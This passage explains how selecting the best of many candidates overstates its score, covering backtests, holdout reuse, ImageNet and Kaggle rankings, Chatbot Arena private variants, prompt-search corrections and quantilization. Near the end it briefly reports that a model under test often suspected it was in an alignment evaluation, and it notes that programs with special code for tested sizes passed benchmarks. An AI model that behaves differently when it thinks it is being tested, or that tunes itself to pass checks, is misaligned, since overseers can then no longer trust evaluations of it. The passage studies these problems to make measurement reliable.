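| A and D | 1 | 8 | −4 | 4th |
| B and C | 3 | 6 | −1 | 4th |

The chosen rule ranks below the median in four of the six cases, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 67%. This is how often the top rule on half of this history ranks below the median on the other half, not the chance that the final winner is bad. Rule 2, which has the best total over all four periods, was the top rule on one half twice, and both times it also came first on the other half.

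If every rule is worthless, the winner should fall below the median about half the time. Bailey and colleagues got 55% when they searched 8,800 combinations of settings on random prices, and 13% when they added a real monthly pattern to the prices. They suggest rejecting a backtest if the figure is above 5%. In some of their simulations worthless rules produced a figure near 100%, but only because they had adjusted each rule's returns to give an overall Sharpe ratio of exactly zero, so a rule that did well in one half of the data had to do badly in the other.

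The figure can also be high when all the rules are good and perform about equally well, since their ranking is then mostly luck. It can be low for a rule that is about to fail if the whole history comes from conditions that no longer hold. Bailey and colleagues warn against searching for rules that make the figure low, because it would then become another score to overfit.

### Hidden attempts

All three methods need a full account of what the researcher tried. Suppose someone tests 1,000 worthless rules on five years of data, and the best has a Sharpe ratio of 1.45, which is about what luck would produce. Its deflated ratio is 50%. If the researcher reports only ten of the rules, the deflated ratio rises to 96%. A reality check on the same ten rules would also be misleading, because the highest average among ten worthless rules is usually much lower than the highest among 1,000.

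Leaving out failed rules or adding rules that were bound to fail also biases the probability of backtest overfitting. If the researcher in the example adds four rules that lose 10% in every period, the chosen rule never ranks lower than fourth out of eight. The probability falls from 67% to zero, although the original rules are no better.

Counting trials is even harder when a program uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. Bailey and colleagues recommend including only the final result of each search. This keeps half-finished rules from distorting the ranks, but the table then doesn't show how much the search learned from the data.

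### Why a held-out set wears out

Held-out cases give an unbiased score even if nobody knows how many candidates were tried, but only as long as nobody uses that score to choose. Blum and Hardt (2015) describe in *The Ladder* how an entrant could exploit repeated scoring in a contest with yes-or-no questions. The entrant submits many sets of random answers, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each of these sets agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, a vote based on 400 random submissions would score about 57% on a test with 4,000 questions, but the entrant would still get only 50% on new questions.

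Ordinary analysis can have the same effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated random data with 10,000 attributes and a random label for each case. Their simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training data and in 10,000 held-out cases, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It appeared more than 63% accurate on the held-out cases, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

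Gallego gives an upper limit on the overstatement, based on standard arguments. Suppose a developer receives k bits of feedback, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, from a test with N independent cases. Feedback can come in at most 2^k patterns, so the developer's method could have led to at most 2^(k+1) candidates, counting those along the way. If scores run from 0 to 1, a standard inequality says that any one of these candidates has a chance of at most e^(−2Nr²) of scoring more than r too high. Multiplying this by the number of candidates and setting the result equal to β gives

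r = √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β))/(2N))

With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's score exceeds its true performance by more than r. This limit grows roughly in proportion to √(k/N), where k is the number of bits of feedback the search receives and N is the number of cases in the record. Choosing the best of 1,000 finished candidates takes only about ten bits, enough to identify the winner. A search that gets one bit in each of 1,000 rounds receives a hundred times as much feedback, and r is about eight times as high for β = 0.05.

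Gallego calculates the limit on overstatement for a ten-round search for faster graphics programs, tested on three configurations. Even if the search receives only one bit of feedback per round, the limit is 1.33, which is more than the whole range of the score, so the guarantee is useless. Reducing the limit to 0.1 would take about 530 configurations, or about 67,000 if the search receives full numerical scores. These figures are for the worst case, but Gallego also proves that a search can reach this rate of overstatement, up to a constant factor, if its programs can recognise individual test cases and treat them differently.

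### Limiting what the test reveals

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a *reusable holdout*, in which the analyst can consult the held-out cases only through a program. When the analyst asks for a classifier's accuracy, for example, the program compares its accuracy on the training and held-out data. If the difference is within a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out figure with some noise added. The program stops answering once it has returned a fixed number of these noisy figures.

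The number of questions the analyst can safely ask grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, n, provided the number of deductions grows more slowly than n². In the experiment with random data, the method prevented the false 63%. But the proof requires far more data than most people have. By the theorem's constants, answering 1,000 questions to within 0.1, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, takes about 17 million held-out cases. The experiment used 10,000, with settings the proof doesn't cover.

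Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler and suits contests. It shows an entrant a new score only if the submission beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, the entrant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many submissions they make. Blum and Hardt proved that after k submissions on n cases, the error in the entrant's best score is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas with ordinary scoring it can reach the order of √(k/n).

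"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" also tests a version that sets the margin automatically, using 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's own, and the few changes in the top ten were small enough to be due to chance. Because entrants had hardly overfitted in this contest, the result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm but doesn't show that it helps.

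*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder has a weakness on small tests that leads to severe overfitting. Entrants can also get around the Ladder by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. The Ladder can also hide small but real improvements because a lucky score remains the one to beat, much as strict acceptance rules hide them in prompt searches.

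### Why rankings on ImageNet and Kaggle held up

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether almost a decade of reusing the same image tests had made them less reliable. They collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another standard collection, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models barely changed. On ImageNet, the top model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

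The models with the highest scores on the old tests tended to lose the least on the new ones. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new test for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If reuse had caused the drops, we would expect newer models to have lost the most, because researchers had spent more years tuning methods on the same test. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder.

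Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found little sign of substantial overfitting in more than 100 Kaggle contests. Kaggle shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data during a contest and uses the rest for the final ranking. The rankings on the two parts mostly agreed. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) presents contests in which the two sets of scores differed widely, but it selected those with the largest gaps, so they show that overfitting can happen on Kaggle but not that it is common.

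The test's large size explains much of this. Recht and colleagues compared models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers commonly use as its test set. For a model that gets 78% of them right, the standard deviation due to chance is about 0.19 percentage points. The best of 1,000 independent and equally good models would therefore score only about 0.6 points above its true accuracy, whereas the real models differed by tens of points.

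Real models are also far from independent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that image classifiers make very similar predictions, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances for one to score well by luck. Blum and Hardt say that researchers who check only whether a new model is clearly better than their last one are in effect already following the Ladder.

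Small tests offer much less protection. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest of abstract puzzles, had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If a system can solve half of such tasks, its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. Among 10,000 independent systems of that ability, the highest score would be about 19 points too high. Real entries resemble one another, so the actual error is probably smaller, but 100 tasks are too few for this much reuse.

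### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, relies on new questions from its users, so developers can't memorise a fixed test. Users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the site calculates each model's score from the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several private variants of a model and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4.

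To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point difference. If that margin is two standard errors, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average.

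Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. A company that tests different variants and releases the best one probably gives its users a better model, as well as getting a score partly raised by luck, so hiding the other results does more harm than running the tests.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score and limit private variants, for example to three at a time. Publishing every score would let readers correct the winner's score for luck, but it wouldn't stop developers from tuning models narrowly to the Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes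 on the leaderboard, but that doesn't explain why two identical models got different scores.

### Correcting scores after a prompt search

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN for developers who have searched for a good prompt. The developer fixes a shortlist of prompts and splits a separate set of questions in half at random. Scores on one half determine how much weight each prompt gets. The estimate is the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half. SIREN averages the estimates from ten such splits and calculates a margin of error that allows for uncertainty in the weights as well as in the scores.

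SIREN was tested on mathematics and law questions with eleven language models and two search methods. The winning prompt's score on the questions used to pick it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. Using the winning prompt's score to judge whether tuning had beaten the default prompt gave the right answer in 109 of 176 cases, compared with 167 using SIREN.

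This comparison favours SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weights. At the setting used in these tests, a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%, so the reference is close to the plain average of the shortlist. A developer who plans to use the winning prompt needs to know how well that prompt performs, which should be better than the shortlist's average.

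A simpler method in the same tests gives a better idea of how much luck contributed. It picks the top prompt on half the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages over ten splits. Its estimates were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's original score in all four combinations of subject and search method, so luck probably accounts for less than a point of the gap Zhang and colleagues report.

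### Waiting for new cases

A developer can also give a dated copy of a finished rule to someone else, who scores it on cases that arise later. The result then doesn't depend on how many rules the developer tried or how often they used the old test, and it reflects any change in conditions. Holding back old prices for testing is weaker protection, as Bailey and colleagues point out, because most researchers already know how the market behaved in those years and may design their rules accordingly.

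The main drawback is the time required. A trading rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years of new returns before its expected gain is two standard errors above zero, and a rule with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16. If the rule fails and the developer revises it, the wait starts again. If the developer seals 20 rules and later picks the best, the winner's curse affects the new record too.

For programs, a test under new conditions can sometimes replace waiting. Gallego recommends conditions that a model can't look up or guess, such as a different distribution of data or an unusual problem size. Two of the tests in that study used sizes of 192 and 1,536, which aren't powers of two, and so exposed programs with special code for common sizes. Gallego also advises measuring speed as well as correctness, since eight of the nine programs tuned only to the tested case gave correct answers on the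 held-out one but ran slower than the original.

A new test is still unreliable if the candidate can recognise it as a test and behave differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

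### Selecting less hard

When the highest scores may hide an undiscovered flaw, the chooser can rely on them less. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed *quantilization*, picking at random from the top fraction q of candidates instead of taking the one with the highest score. The candidates must come from a source that is safe to draw from at random.

Quantilization picks at random from the top fraction q of candidates, so each candidate is at most 1/q times as likely to win as in a random draw from all of them. The expected harm is therefore also at most 1/q times as large, whatever the harm is and however it relates to the record. For example, if one candidate in 1,000 is dangerous, picking at random from the top 10% gives at most a 1 in 100 chance of choosing a dangerous one. Taking the top scorer offers no such protection, because the dangerous candidate may always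 score highest.

The amount that luck or other errors can raise the winner's record is also limited. By the inequality that limits the error in best-of-n selection, the chosen candidate's average error exceeds the overall average by at most √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations. This holds even for errors with heavy tails, provided their variance is finite. The limit is 3 standard deviations when q is 10%, compared with 7 for the best of 100.

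Quantilization, which picks at random from the top scorers, selects a less skilled winner on average when the record is sound. With 100 candidates and equal amounts of normally distributed skill and luck, a random pick from the top ten has an average skill 1.22 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for the top scorer. The risk of a bad choice also grows with the number of picks. Quantilization therefore makes most sense when a single bad choice could do great harm and ordinary candidates are known to be safe.

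Stopping a search early limits the same kinds of error. The developer periodically tests the current candidate on fresh cases and stops when those results no longer improve. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law guarantees that some optimisation helps when its conditions hold, but it doesn't determine when to stop. The checks also gradually use up the fresh cases, although choosing among ten stopping points takes only about three bits of feedback.

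A chooser can also keep several candidates, as an investor does by dividing money among funds. In the example, keeping all of the top ten gives the same expected skill as picking one of them at random, 1.22. The result is much less uncertain, since the standard deviation of their average skill is about 0.22, compared with 0.71 for the skill of a single top scorer.

Retesting those ten is an efficient way to find the best one. If the chooser gives each a second test of the same length and picks the one with the highest average score, the winner's skill averages about 2.0. Testing all 100 candidates twice would raise that only to 2.05, and would take 100 extra tests instead of ten.

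### Choosing one of 50 forecasters

Suppose an agency wants to hire one of 50 forecasters who have all answered the same 200 questions. It could choose based on all 200 and then shrink the winner's score toward the group average, or choose based on 150 and measure the winner's skill on the other 50.

A forecaster's lead is how far their average Brier score is below the group's average, since lower scores are better. Suppose true leads have a standard deviation of 0.02, and luck on a single question, excluding luck that all forecasters share, has a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose also that both are normally distributed and that the forecasters report honestly, although a prize for the winner alone might discourage honesty. The highest of 50 standard normal draws averages 2.25.

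| | Choose on 200 and shrink | Choose on 150, measure on 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the records used to choose | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Winner's average measured lead | 0.055 | 0.058 |
| Winner's average true lead | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| Typical error in the final estimate of the lead | 0.012 | 0.028 |

If the agency holds back 50 of the 200 questions for the final estimate, it selects a forecaster whose true lead is only about 5% smaller than if it had used all 200. But luck on so few questions more than doubles the error in the estimate.

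Shrinkage requires the agency to estimate the reliability from the 50 records. In this example, its estimate would typically fall between 0.58 and 0.72, a range that changes the winner's estimated lead by only about 0.004 in either direction.

Holding questions back makes more sense if the forecasters are programs and their developers can see the results. The developers could then tune the programs to the 150 questions, and the shrinkage formula wouldn't account for that. But a test of 50 held-back questions would reveal only a large failure. Even without tuning, the winner's true lead of 0.035 is only 1.2 standard errors above zero on 50 questions, and the agency would need to hold back about 130 to raise that to two standard errors.
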